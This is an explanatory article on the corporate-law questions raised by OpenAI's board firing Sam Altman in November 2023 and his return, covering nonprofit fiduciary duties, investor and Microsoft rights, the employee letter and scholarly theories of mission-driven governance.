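# Ann M. Lipton on the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

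## Ann Lipton and how OpenAI was governed in 2023

Ann M. Lipton is an American professor of corporate law who writes regularly for the Business Law Prof Blog, a news and comment site for academics in her field. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The case was unusual for corporate law. The board answered to no shareholders. It ran a charity that controlled a business in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether such a board could govern a company whose investors and staff had other interests.

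Lipton studies how corporations are governed, how they treat their investors and what part they play in society, according to Colorado Law's *Getting to Know Professor Ann Lipton* (2025). Before teaching, she litigated in New York for more than ten years, mostly for investors suing companies. In November 2023 her permanent post was at Tulane University in New Orleans. Tulane University's *Ann Lipton* lists her as Michael M. Fleishman Associate Professor in Business Law and Entrepreneurship. According to her curriculum vitae at Colorado Law, she was a visitor at the University of Chicago from August to December 2023, teaching mergers and acquisitions. An article from the weeks of the crisis could therefore fairly have given either affiliation. In August 2025 she moved to the University of Colorado, where she holds the Laurence W. DeMuth Chair of Business Law.

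She also hosts *Shareholder Primacy*, a podcast on investors and securities law, with the activist investor Michael Levin. She described it in June 2025 as recently started, so it began well after the crisis. It is named after the doctrine that directors should run a corporation for the benefit of its shareholders, which is also the subject of much of her scholarship. In the *Harvard Law Review* in 2024, she reviewed a book that defends the doctrine, and her 2020 article *Not Everything is About Investors* argues for compulsory disclosure to people other than shareholders. OpenAI is close to an extreme case for these interests, because the board at the top had no shareholders. The titles of her articles do not show what she thought of the firing, however.

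### Lipton's comments on OpenAI

No post, article or interview in which Lipton discusses the firing or Altman's return has come to light, so a dated list of her comments on the crisis itself has no entries. The curriculum vitae does record three later press articles that quoted her on OpenAI:

- 27 December 2024, Reuters: OpenAI's plan for a new for-profit structure.
- 10 February 2025, *Financial Times*: a $100 billion offer for control of OpenAI from a consortium under Elon Musk.
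- 14 May 2025, Sherwood News: who would gain if OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

These entries show that reporters consulted her about OpenAI's ownership and control, but not what she told them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), a critical study of the governance of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, also lists her in its acknowledgements among many scholars who commented on it, but this is not evidence that she agrees with the study.

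The gap also doesn't show that she kept quiet in November 2023. Her blog was then on Typepad, a commercial host, at the address listed in the Library of Congress' *Business Law Prof Blog* record. The Library has archived that address since March 2007. Typepad shut down on 30 September 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Association of American Law Schools will house TaxProf Blog*, which covers another law blog that went offline that day. Before the closure, the legal publisher LexBlog secured exports of 51 blogs from the Law Professor Blog Network, containing more than 220,000 posts, according to Practice Source's *Lex Blog Are Working With Law Prof Law Blog Network*. The Business Law Prof Blog moved to a new address, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's site on corporate law, was still linking to its new posts in December 2026. A post by Lipton from the week of the firing may well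 exist in the Library's archive, in LexBlog's exports or at the new address.

Other lawyers have written at length about the arrangement that any such post would have had to deal with.

### A charity with a business underneath

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its articles of incorporation, quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), state that its charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The letter, from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives, former OpenAI employees and others, argues that although OpenAI was trying to build AGI, its purpose was to benefit humanity, not to build AGI. On that reading, a director could vote to slow the work or stop a product and still be doing what the articles required.

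The charity was a non-stock corporation run by a board of directors. It had no shares and therefore no owners, as the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Profit or Purpose* explains.

Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, recount that the board concluded that gifts and grants could not pay for the charitable purpose, and so created a structure that could take private investment. The main part, from 2019, was a capped-profit subsidiary that took investors' money, limited their returns and remained under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the charity. Employees also held interests in the company's profits. By 2023, both investors and employees stood to gain if the business grew more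 valuable, but neither group had a vote on who sat on the charity's board.

OpenAI's founders separated the layers to keep financial motives from driving business decisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024). Investors and staff received profits up to the cap, but the charity's directors controlled the whole enterprise and could hire and fire its chief executive. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024), the lawyers Michael Peregrine, Robert Louthian and Charles Elson stress that boards ordinarily have this power. Corporate law makes the board responsible for the conduct of the business and generally has no place for an all-powerful chief executive whom the board merely advises.

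Unusually, OpenAI's investors had no seats on its board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital investors usually take a large risk in return for board seats and preferred shares, which carry special rights. Often they hold most of the votes as well. At the software startup NetScaler, for example, the venture firm Sequoia eventually held 60% of the company and the founder held 3%. Investors in that position can replace a chief executive they dislike or protect one they like.

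Microsoft could do neither at OpenAI. It had put in $13 billion but had no seat on the board, Confino (2023) reported during the crisis in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. ProMarket, a publication on competition and corporate power, describes the arrangement as effectively a joint venture with Microsoft under the formal and exclusive control of the nonprofit's board. Formal authority is decision-making power granted by law and corporate documents, and Microsoft had none over the charity. It did have bargaining power, the ability to change a decision by withholding something the organisation needs, such as money, labour or computing.

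### Six directors and no electorate

Just before the firing, the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The outside directors made up only half of the board, but Sutskever joined them to remove Altman, giving them a majority of four. Brockman was not part of the meeting, according to Fan and Nguyen.

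OpenAI's charity had a self-perpetuating board, meaning that only the directors could elect or remove its members. In a company with shareholders, a board that angers them can lose its seats at the next election, and large investors sometimes get their way just by threatening a vote. OpenAI's charity had no such election. Four directors could therefore remove their own chairman from the chair without asking anyone else, and, short of legal action, nobody could replace those four unless they agreed to go. Legal experts told Godoy (2023), in *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, that few people could force a change in OpenAI's governance and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was not among them.

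An arrangement like this is governance by mission, in which final control belongs to people charged with serving a stated purpose rather than earning a return for investors. It prevents investors from voting the mission away, but it also leaves no outside voter able to correct directors who serve the mission badly.

### What the law asks of such directors

The main legal check on a board without voters is fiduciary duty, which requires directors to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and the purpose or people it serves. According to Foley & Lardner, care means being reasonably informed of the important facts before deciding, and loyalty means putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. Rimon (2026) summarises comments on the OpenAI dispute by the lawyer Mark Franco, who adds a third duty for nonprofit directors. This duty, obedience, broadly means keeping the organisation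 to its stated purpose and its own rules.

Delaware's general corporation statute applies to nonprofit corporations in largely the same way as to businesses, and in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) the Delaware Supreme Court measured the duties of nonprofit directors by standards that courts had developed for businesses. But while directors of an ordinary business owe their loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, OpenAI's directors owed theirs to a corporation that existed for a charitable purpose.

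OpenAI's charter, a public statement of its principles, went further and said, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Confino quotes the line, which conveys the spirit of the arrangement well but is legally imprecise, since humanity cannot hire a lawyer or vote on a director. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries. The state's statement on OpenAI describes this role in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The Attorney General could therefore hold the board to its purpose, but had a whole state's business to attend to and was not watching the company every day, as an investor might.

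Courts rarely second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted properly, and they leave a decision alone if the directors made it in good faith, on an informed basis and without a conflict of interest. A challenger must first produce facts that defeat this presumption, for instance that the directors barely looked at the evidence or stood to profit personally. If the challenger fails, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule would protect directors who studied a chief executive's conduct, had nothing to gain personally, and dismissed someone whom customers and staff adored, even if sales then collapsed. It would not protect them if they had fired the same person to make room for a director's brother.

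Choosing and removing a chief executive is a standard example of a decision the rule covers. Franco notes that nonprofit boards generally have broad discretion over executive leadership, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a report in November 2026 under the headline "Chancery Rules Business Judgment Shields Directors for CEO Firing" (Chancery is Delaware's specialist business court). This does not establish whether OpenAI's directors met the rule's conditions in 2023. Even a decision that meets them all can be undone, because the rule restrains judges but not a company's employees or its largest investor.

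### 17 to 22 November 2023

Fan and Nguyen give the following sequence.

- **17 November:** The board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as president, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
- **18 November:** Sources told reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back, under pressure from investors and employees.
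- **19 November:** Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, took over as interim chief executive, and Murati returned to her old post.
- **20 November:** Microsoft said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new lab for AI research. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them.
- **22 November:** Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, neither with a board seat. The new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor as chairman, Larry Summers and, from the old board, D'Angelo. OpenAI had announced the agreement in principle late the previous evening, California time, which is why some accounts date the return to 21 November.

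## The firing: the board's authority and what it owed investors and Microsoft

Politico quoted Lipton on OpenAI on 27 November 2023, within days of Altman's return, in Ben Schreckinger's article "OpenAI and the future of the corporation", according to her curriculum vitae at Colorado Law. Her three other known comments on OpenAI came later. What she told Politico has not been found, and the reasoning below comes from other lawyers and the courts. Before the firing, four news organisations had quoted her on a similar dispute at Ben & Jerry's, where a board charged with guarding the company's social mission defied its parent company, Unilever.

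### Who may dismiss a chief executive

Altman was both chief executive and a director, and the board needed a separate power to remove him from each post. As chief executive he was an officer, and lawyers writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog describe an officer as the board's delegate. Directors appoint officers and can dismiss them by majority vote, with or without a good reason, unless the corporation's governing documents set a stricter rule. An employment contract may require the company to pay a dismissed executive, but a court will not ordinarily make a board keep a chief executive it no longer wants.

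Altman was also a director. In an ordinary Delaware company, only the shareholders or, in rare cases, a court can remove a director. OpenAI's charity had no shareholders, so the board's power to remove him had to come from its governing documents, chiefly its bylaws, or internal rules. Bylaws commonly set how many votes a removal requires and how much notice directors must get before a meeting. A mistake on either point could have invalidated the removal, however good the board's reasons, because judges do not defer to a board on whether it followed its own rules.

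Delaware has a fast procedure for the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds an office. Neither Altman nor Brockman used it. This is only weak evidence that the board's vote was valid, because Altman soon had better ways to return.

### What "consistently candid" had to establish

In their announcement, quoted by Fan and Nguyen, the directors said that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's ability "to exercise its responsibilities" and that they no longer had confidence in him. Corporate law did not require them to prove the claim about his candour, because a board may dismiss a chief executive simply for losing confidence in him. Judges do not normally review whether that loss of confidence was justified.

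The board's stated reason for firing Altman would have mattered as evidence if someone had sued. A plaintiff could have tried to show that the complaint about his candour was a pretext, or that the directors had made no effort to check it. If a court had found either, the directors might have lost the protection of the business judgment rule.

As examples, Toner said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Former directors also testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026). These accusations come from one side of the dispute, but directors who honestly believed them after reasonable inquiry would have kept the rule's protection even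 if some turned out to be wrong.

Candour from the chief executive also mattered more to this board than to most, because its outside directors had other jobs and relied heavily on him for their knowledge of the company. They had no large investor beside them with its own analysts and questions. Toner said the decision was about the board's ability "to effectively supervise the company", a remark that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quoted in a letter to California's attorney general. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote at the time that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Neither the announcement nor Shear's account supports the common description of the firing as a choice of safety over profit.

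### Whom the directors served

*Oberly v. Kirby* supplies the test for directors of a Delaware charity. Charles Oberly, then the state's Attorney General, had challenged the people running a family's charitable foundation, and the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether to judge them as trustees or as business directors. A court can undo a deal that a trustee makes with the trust for personal gain, even if the price was fair, but business directors with a similar conflict can defend the deal by proving that it was fair. The court applied the business standards because the foundation was a corporation, not a trust. Foley & Lardner (2024) cite this passage in their commentary on OpenAI.

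The court also held, however, that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. A judge would therefore have used business law to decide how closely to examine the OpenAI board's conduct, but the directors were supposed to pursue the charity's stated purpose. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* makes a similar point about the press coverage, most of which focused on Altman even though the charity was legally the central party.

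The duty to protect the charity's assets complicates this a little. Its most valuable asset was its control of a successful business, so a director who ignored whether that business would survive would have neglected part of the job. The board could therefore consider investors' money, but as a means to the charity's purpose.

### What the investors had agreed to

The charity owned only 2% of the business it controlled, while employees and investors other than Microsoft owned 49%, according to Semafor figures cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI investors consider suing board after Altman's ouster*. That leaves 49% for Microsoft. The business was a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can arrange control almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement, and OpenAI's agreement put the charity in charge. If votes had followed ownership, the charity would have needed support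 from other owners to win any contested vote.

OpenAI also warned investors in the agreement that they could lose their whole contribution and never see a return. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might be hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. The agreement also put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. An investor who signs such a document will struggle to persuade a judge that the directors had promised to put returns first. That is true even though Microsoft presumably didn't think of its $13 billion as a gift, and OpenAI hadn't raised the money by presenting itself as a bad investment.

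Besides containing a warning, the operating agreement altered the default duties of those in charge so that their primary duty was to the charitable mission, as the campaigners of Not For Private Gain pointed out in a later letter about OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware allows the parties to an LLC agreement to reduce or even abolish the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe to investors, leaving only a narrow duty not to defeat the contract in bad faith.

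This is why Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thought that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue. According to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2023), he also thought that the use of an LLC may have further insulated the charity's directors from investors. An investor would have had to identify a duty that the agreement left in place, overcome the business judgment rule, and then deal with the fact that OpenAI had described this kind of loss in writing. Investors could have had a much better claim if the directors had moved the company's models into a firm of their own or lied to people who were buying shares in the business. A warning about donations would not have excused that conduct.

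### Microsoft's contracts

Besides investing in OpenAI, Microsoft supplied its computing and used its models under contracts. A contract right entitles its holder to what the other side promised, or to compensation. Suppose OpenAI had promised Microsoft access to its models for ten years and a new chief executive cut off that access in the third. Microsoft could have sued over the broken promise, but it could not have used the contract to choose the chief executive or undo the removal of the previous one unless the contract included such a right.

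Events in November 2023 suggest that Microsoft had no power to veto the firing. Fortune, citing Axios, reported that Nadella learned of it one minute before the public did. Three days later he told Bloomberg, "Surprises are bad," and he called for changes in OpenAI's governance. He would presumably have used a veto if he had one.

Microsoft's strength was commercial. OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, as the journalist Jeremy Kahn wrote in a passage that Fortune (2023) reprinted. Kahn concluded that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft without putting it in writing. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the apt term "investor-supplier". "Control" slightly overstates Microsoft's power on the day of the firing, since it could not stop the vote, although it could make the aftermath very difficult for OpenAI.

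### Who could take the board to court

Investors had little ground to sue, but others had more, chiefly state attorneys general. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, is addressed to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, and calls them OpenAI's "primary regulators." Attorneys general act for a charity's beneficiaries, so if they had sued over the firing, they would have had to show harm to the charity's purpose or property, not just a fall in the value of Microsoft's stake.

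This power is real but slow to take effect. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder making grants. The two attorneys general rejected the plan and won large concessions, according to the lawyer Tyler Whitmer in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. That process took months, whereas the contest over Altman lasted five days.

Fellow directors can also sue, but they were unlikely to do so here, because the four who remained once Altman and Brockman were gone had all voted for the removal. Sutskever, who publicly regretted his part within three days, was the only plausible plaintiff among them.

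Donors generally cannot sue a charity's directors for running it in the wrong way. Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School told Fortune (2024) that it would be "very worrisome" if everyone who gave to a charity, or merely cared about it, could do so. She doubted that Musk, an early donor who had accused OpenAI's directors of failing the mission, had standing, the legal right to bring that claim. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but that trial concerned OpenAI's move towards profit and did not test whether the board could fire Altman.

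The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, can tax improper private benefits and, in a serious case, withdraw a charity's tax exemption. It can't reinstate a chief executive, and it has little to investigate when a board dismisses one without enriching anybody.

### Safety at the price of the company

A hypothetical case shows how much a corporation's purpose can change the legal answer. A company worth $10 billion earns most of its money from one AI model. Its directors receive good evidence that the model helps unskilled criminals break into hospital computers, and that no available fix will stop this. They withdraw the model, and the company's value falls to $2 billion.

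When shareholders sue the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, the court applies the business judgment rule. If the directors meet its conditions, they will probably win, since they can argue that selling a dangerous product would have brought lawsuits, regulation and perhaps ruin. The court will not check whether those costs would have exceeded $8 billion.

The directors' position would be much weaker if the minutes showed that they expected no benefit to shareholders, even in the long run, and withdrew the model purely for the sake of the public. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about the classified advertising site Craigslist, the Court of Chancery refused to let the controllers of a for-profit corporation defend its public-service culture by measures that openly put stockholder value aside. A well-advised board would find a business reason, as it often could, and record it,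 though shareholders could still vote the directors out.

The same minutes would be a defence for the nonprofit board, because an honest, informed judgment that the model was harming people would concern the charity's own purpose. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, explained on a Lawfare podcast that a nonprofit must put its charitable purpose above shareholders' interests, and that an attorney general can take it to court if it does not. Directors who believed the model was hurting the public but kept it on sale for the $8 billion would run a greater legal risk than if they withdrew it, because they would be inviting that suit.

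The charity's directors would still have to consider the lost money. With $2 billion left, the charity might be unable to do further research, and a less careful rival might sell a similar model to the same customers. A board that ignored these effects would be serving the mission carelessly, but one that weighed them and still withdrew the model would very probably be safe under the standards in *Oberly*. OpenAI's directors seem to have reasoned similarly. According to the staff's letter of 20 November 2023, they told company leaders that allowing OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. That sounds outrageous from a company director but may be correct from the director of a charity, depending on what would have happened next, which nobody knew.

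### The lawyer's warning

Toner later said that a company lawyer had argued the opposite during the crisis, warning the directors that they could breach their fiduciary duties to investors if OpenAI fell apart (Robison 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). She called this an "intimidation" tactic and answered that OpenAI was an unusual organisation in which the mission came first.

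The warning had some basis in law. In *USACafes* (1991), the Court of Chancery held that directors of a company managing a partnership can themselves owe duties to the partnership's investors, and Delaware judges have since applied the idea to LLCs. OpenAI's charity controlled an LLC with outside investors. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have told the charity's directors that the companies in between did not automatically free them from every duty to those investors.

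Two things limit the argument. *USACafes* mainly concerned people who use their control to enrich themselves at investors' expense, and dismissing Altman did not obviously enrich anyone. An LLC agreement can also displace the duty, and OpenAI's had put the mission first. Even in an ordinary company, collapse does not by itself prove a breach. Toner had the stronger legal argument on what is known, although the full agreement might contain qualifications that the familiar extracts lack.

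A more serious objection is to the law itself. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, treats people who can override investors for the sake of a mission as a danger to the companies they guard. A critic may say the arrangement is flawed precisely because it lets directors destroy billions of dollars of other people's money and owe those people nothing. Defenders answer that investors read the terms and bought anyway. That is a good answer for Microsoft, but a weaker one for employees with a share in the profits, who had much less power to bargain over the terms.

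### Lawful, and badly handled

Much of the criticism in November 2023 was about how the board fired Altman, not whether it had the power to. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that "bad governance can destroy a company" and that Silicon Valley tends to neglect it. The directors had given Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, a minute's notice, and their announcement gave no example of what Altman had concealed.

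Directors can be legally at fault for preparing poorly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without having seen the merger agreement. The case is only partly comparable to OpenAI's. A critic could say that OpenAI's board also made a huge decision without learning what would follow, but the *Van Gorkom* directors knew little about the value of the company they were selling, whereas OpenAI's directors say they had known for years how Altman dealt with them. They misjudged the reaction to the firing. People familiar with the board's thinking told reporters that it had expected pressure from investors and the press but not such a revolt among the staff, partly because senior leaders at OpenAI had themselves complained to it about Altman. Such a bad forecast is a serious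 mistake in a director, but courts rarely treat it as gross negligence.

The argument over blame resumed at Musk's trial, with testimony that the board had followed bad legal advice. The experts Atkins (2026) consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known what was coming. That may well be right, and it would explain why the board gave Nadella only a minute's notice. But it does not explain why the directors still published no detailed account of their reasons in the days afterwards, when Altman already knew of his removal and hundreds of employees were deciding whether to leave.

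## The employee letter, Altman's return and the lessons for governance by mission

OpenAI's staff answered the firing with a letter to the board on Monday, 20 November 2023. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all this work" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*) and that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company. They demanded that every remaining director resign, that two new independent directors join the board, and that both men return. No comment by Lipton on the letter, on what the board owed its employees or on the lessons for governance by mission has turned up. Other scholars who have written about the episode at length disagree about whether the board had too little power or too much.

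### The letter and Microsoft's offer

The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, according to the letter as published in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, but they then said they would do so imminently unless the board met their demands. They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said publicly that it would match their pay.

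The threat would have been much weaker without that offer. Good AI researchers could find work easily, but hundreds of people can't move together to a company that has no money or computers yet, and some would have had second thoughts if they had to apply for jobs one at a time.

Published counts of the signatures differ, partly because people kept signing. An early InformationWeek report gave more than 500. For 20 November, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, give 700 of 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700. On 21 November, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported 725 or more of about 770, and Wolfe (2023), in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*, reported 749 of 770. In every count except the earliest, more than nine in ten employees had signed. The signers included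 Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days before, and Murati, the board's first choice to replace him.

### The terms of return

The staff got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman came back, three of the four directors left, and Bret Taylor, whom the signatories had suggested for the board, became its chairman. But D'Angelo stayed, though the staff had called on him to resign too, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. The new board promised an independent review of the affair.

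A speaker on Capitalisn't concluded that the board had proved "toothless". That is a little harsh, since nobody could seat new directors quickly without the old directors' votes, and those directors used their votes to bargain. ProMarket, by contrast, treats the board's power to oust Altman over Microsoft's objection as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper, because federal tax rules required independent directors to have the final say. The two judgements are compatible, since the board had the authority to fire Altman but could not make the firing last.

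Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. This formal gain was modest given that Microsoft had just helped to reverse the board's decision, and the company gave up the observer seat in July 2024.

Fortune (2023) criticised the new board because both women had gone, leaving only white men. Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, told the magazine that OpenAI needed directors who knew more about AI. This matters for the mission because a board that must decide whether a model is safe needs somebody who can question the engineers. Toner had worked on AI policy for years, whereas Summers was an economist and former Treasury secretary.

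### How the staff reversed a lawful vote

A board can dismiss a chief executive on its own authority, but it can't make anyone work for the next one. OpenAI's directors controlled its name, models and contracts, but the people who knew how to build the next model were free to leave. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. At Microsoft, OpenAI's staff would have had the data centres they already used, and Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's existing models.

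Investors rarely have this kind of power. An angry shareholder can sell, but the company keeps the same staff and machines. If the staff leave, the company loses much of what made its shares valuable. Microsoft could do comparable damage by withdrawing its computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 survey of AI law.

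The letter also changed the choice before the directors. On Friday they had chosen between Altman and another chief executive at an OpenAI that the charity controlled. By Monday, if they didn't take Altman back, he and most of OpenAI's researchers would probably go to Microsoft, which answers to shareholders and has no charitable mission. A director who cared only about the mission and still believed every complaint about Altman could have voted in good faith to reinstate him. The directors had earlier said that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, but that made sense only if the work would stop or slow down. After Microsoft's offer, the work would probably have continued under someone else's control.

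None of this gave the staff a legal claim to Altman's return. Directors of a Delaware corporation do not owe fiduciary duties to employees as employees. Employees must rely on their contracts and on employment law. OpenAI's staff also held interests in the profits, but those gave them only the weak rights of investors. The directors did have to consider the staff for the charity's sake, since it could hardly pursue its purpose without them, and this gave the directors a strong practical reason to explain the firing properly.

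Peregrine, Louthian and Elson draw a related lesson in the CLS Blue Sky Blog, advising organisations to confirm with everyone involved that the board must monitor the chief executive, "no matter how valuable". The advice is sensible, but it's hard to believe that briefing staff on fiduciary duty would have kept the board's decision to fire Altman from being reversed.

### Loyalty, judgement or money

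People who admire the letter can point out that Altman's colleagues knew the company better than three outside directors did, and that many had joined because they believed in its mission. Their strongest example is Sutskever, who had heard the case against Altman and voted on it, but wanted him back within three days. On this view, the signatures show loyalty to a good leader, or at least a sound judgement that the board had blundered.

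Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz give the signatures less weight. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, which first appeared on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they write that the protest might have meant more if the employees had not hoped to profit from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. Most of the directors who removed Altman had no stake in the business. The three scholars think those directors acted responsibly if, as it seemed, they were losing the ability to supervise him.

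*Amoral Drift* reports that during the crisis, investors were pulling out of deals that would have let employees sell their equity, and that some considered valuing it at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees were able to sell to Thrive Capital, a venture firm that had campaigned for his return. The price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

Suppose an engineer expects $2 million from such a sale. She will sign the letter if she thinks the board has wronged Altman, but she may also sign if she thinks the board is right about him and she needs the money for a house she has already made an offer on. An outsider can therefore learn little about Altman from her signature. She may still be sincere, and people with a stake in a company are often the first to notice when a board is ruining it. Toner has said that the staff heard of only two possible outcomes,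 Altman's return or the end of the company, and that people were afraid to oppose him. She is hardly neutral, but the signatures were not secret, so such fear could have influenced who signed.

The signatures were much better evidence of what would happen next. If even half of the employees who signed were willing to quit, whatever their reasons, the board could not run OpenAI without giving way.

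### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments under market pressure. Their argument is about takeovers. Suppose a chemical company has a million small shareholders, most of whom would rather it didn't pollute. A bidder offers them 20% above the market price and plans to recover the money by polluting. Each shareholder knows that a few shares won't decide the outcome, so nearly all of them sell, and the bidder gains control even though most of the owners dislike the plan. Managers who see this coming may start polluting first, to keep their jobs.

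*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI's founders guarded against investors, who had no vote, and bidders, who could not buy the charity, but not against the employees and suppliers it relied on. A startup can seldom pay scarce researchers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. The chapter calls these researchers and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profits, as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees paid only a salary tend to dislike risky strategies because they could lose their jobs. Equity encourages them to accept the risk, and AI researchers had little reason to fear unemployment anyway.

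Lipton considers several remedies and finds a problem with each. A company could give its staff more shares when it meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents, but somebody must measure safety, and a danger that appears in twenty years will not affect shares that an employee receives in three. It could instead pay staff in cash borrowed on unusual terms, for instance through bonds it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few lenders with enough money would agree to that. Researchers who think the dangers are exaggerated can also join a less scrupulous company that pays more.

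Changing the directors' legal duties would not remove the pressure either. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, discusses the law professor Roberto Tallarita's argument that judges can leave ordinary boards alone largely because other forces push managers towards what investors want. Those forces are competition for capital and workers, the threat of takeover and the design of executive pay. Nothing as strong pushes managers towards a charitable goal, so a nonprofit board has the same freedom as a business board but far less help in using it well.

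Amoral drift explains Altman's return better than his firing, since a board that had drifted towards profit would never have fired him. Lipton speculates that the drift had taken place around the directors, among the staff and at Microsoft, and that the directors may not have noticed how far it had gone. This fits the reports that the staff's revolt surprised the board.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter are more interested in why the crisis began. They write about "guardians", people who appoint one another and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians may do too much, though they accept that guardians can also do too little and give in to money, which is the usual complaint. Investors cannot dismiss guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for success at something as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians can therefore hurt investors and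 set back their own cause at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their model is Ben & Jerry's. In July 2021 the directors in charge of its social mission announced that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their securities in Unilever, its parent company, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the long dispute that followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli business everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision left the sales harder to end than before.

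According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI repeated the pattern. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, yet Altman returned and most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left too and founded competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at risk would have let either crisis happen. They predict that few companies will choose such guardians again without a safeguard like Anthropic's, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders remove them.

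The argument is stronger on the danger to investors than on the damage to the mission, although the investors came to no harm. Three months after the firing, Thrive was buying at nearly three times the previous year's valuation. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", but that depends on what would have happened if the board had kept Altman. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, might have left even then. The argument also rests on only two cases, and the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down.

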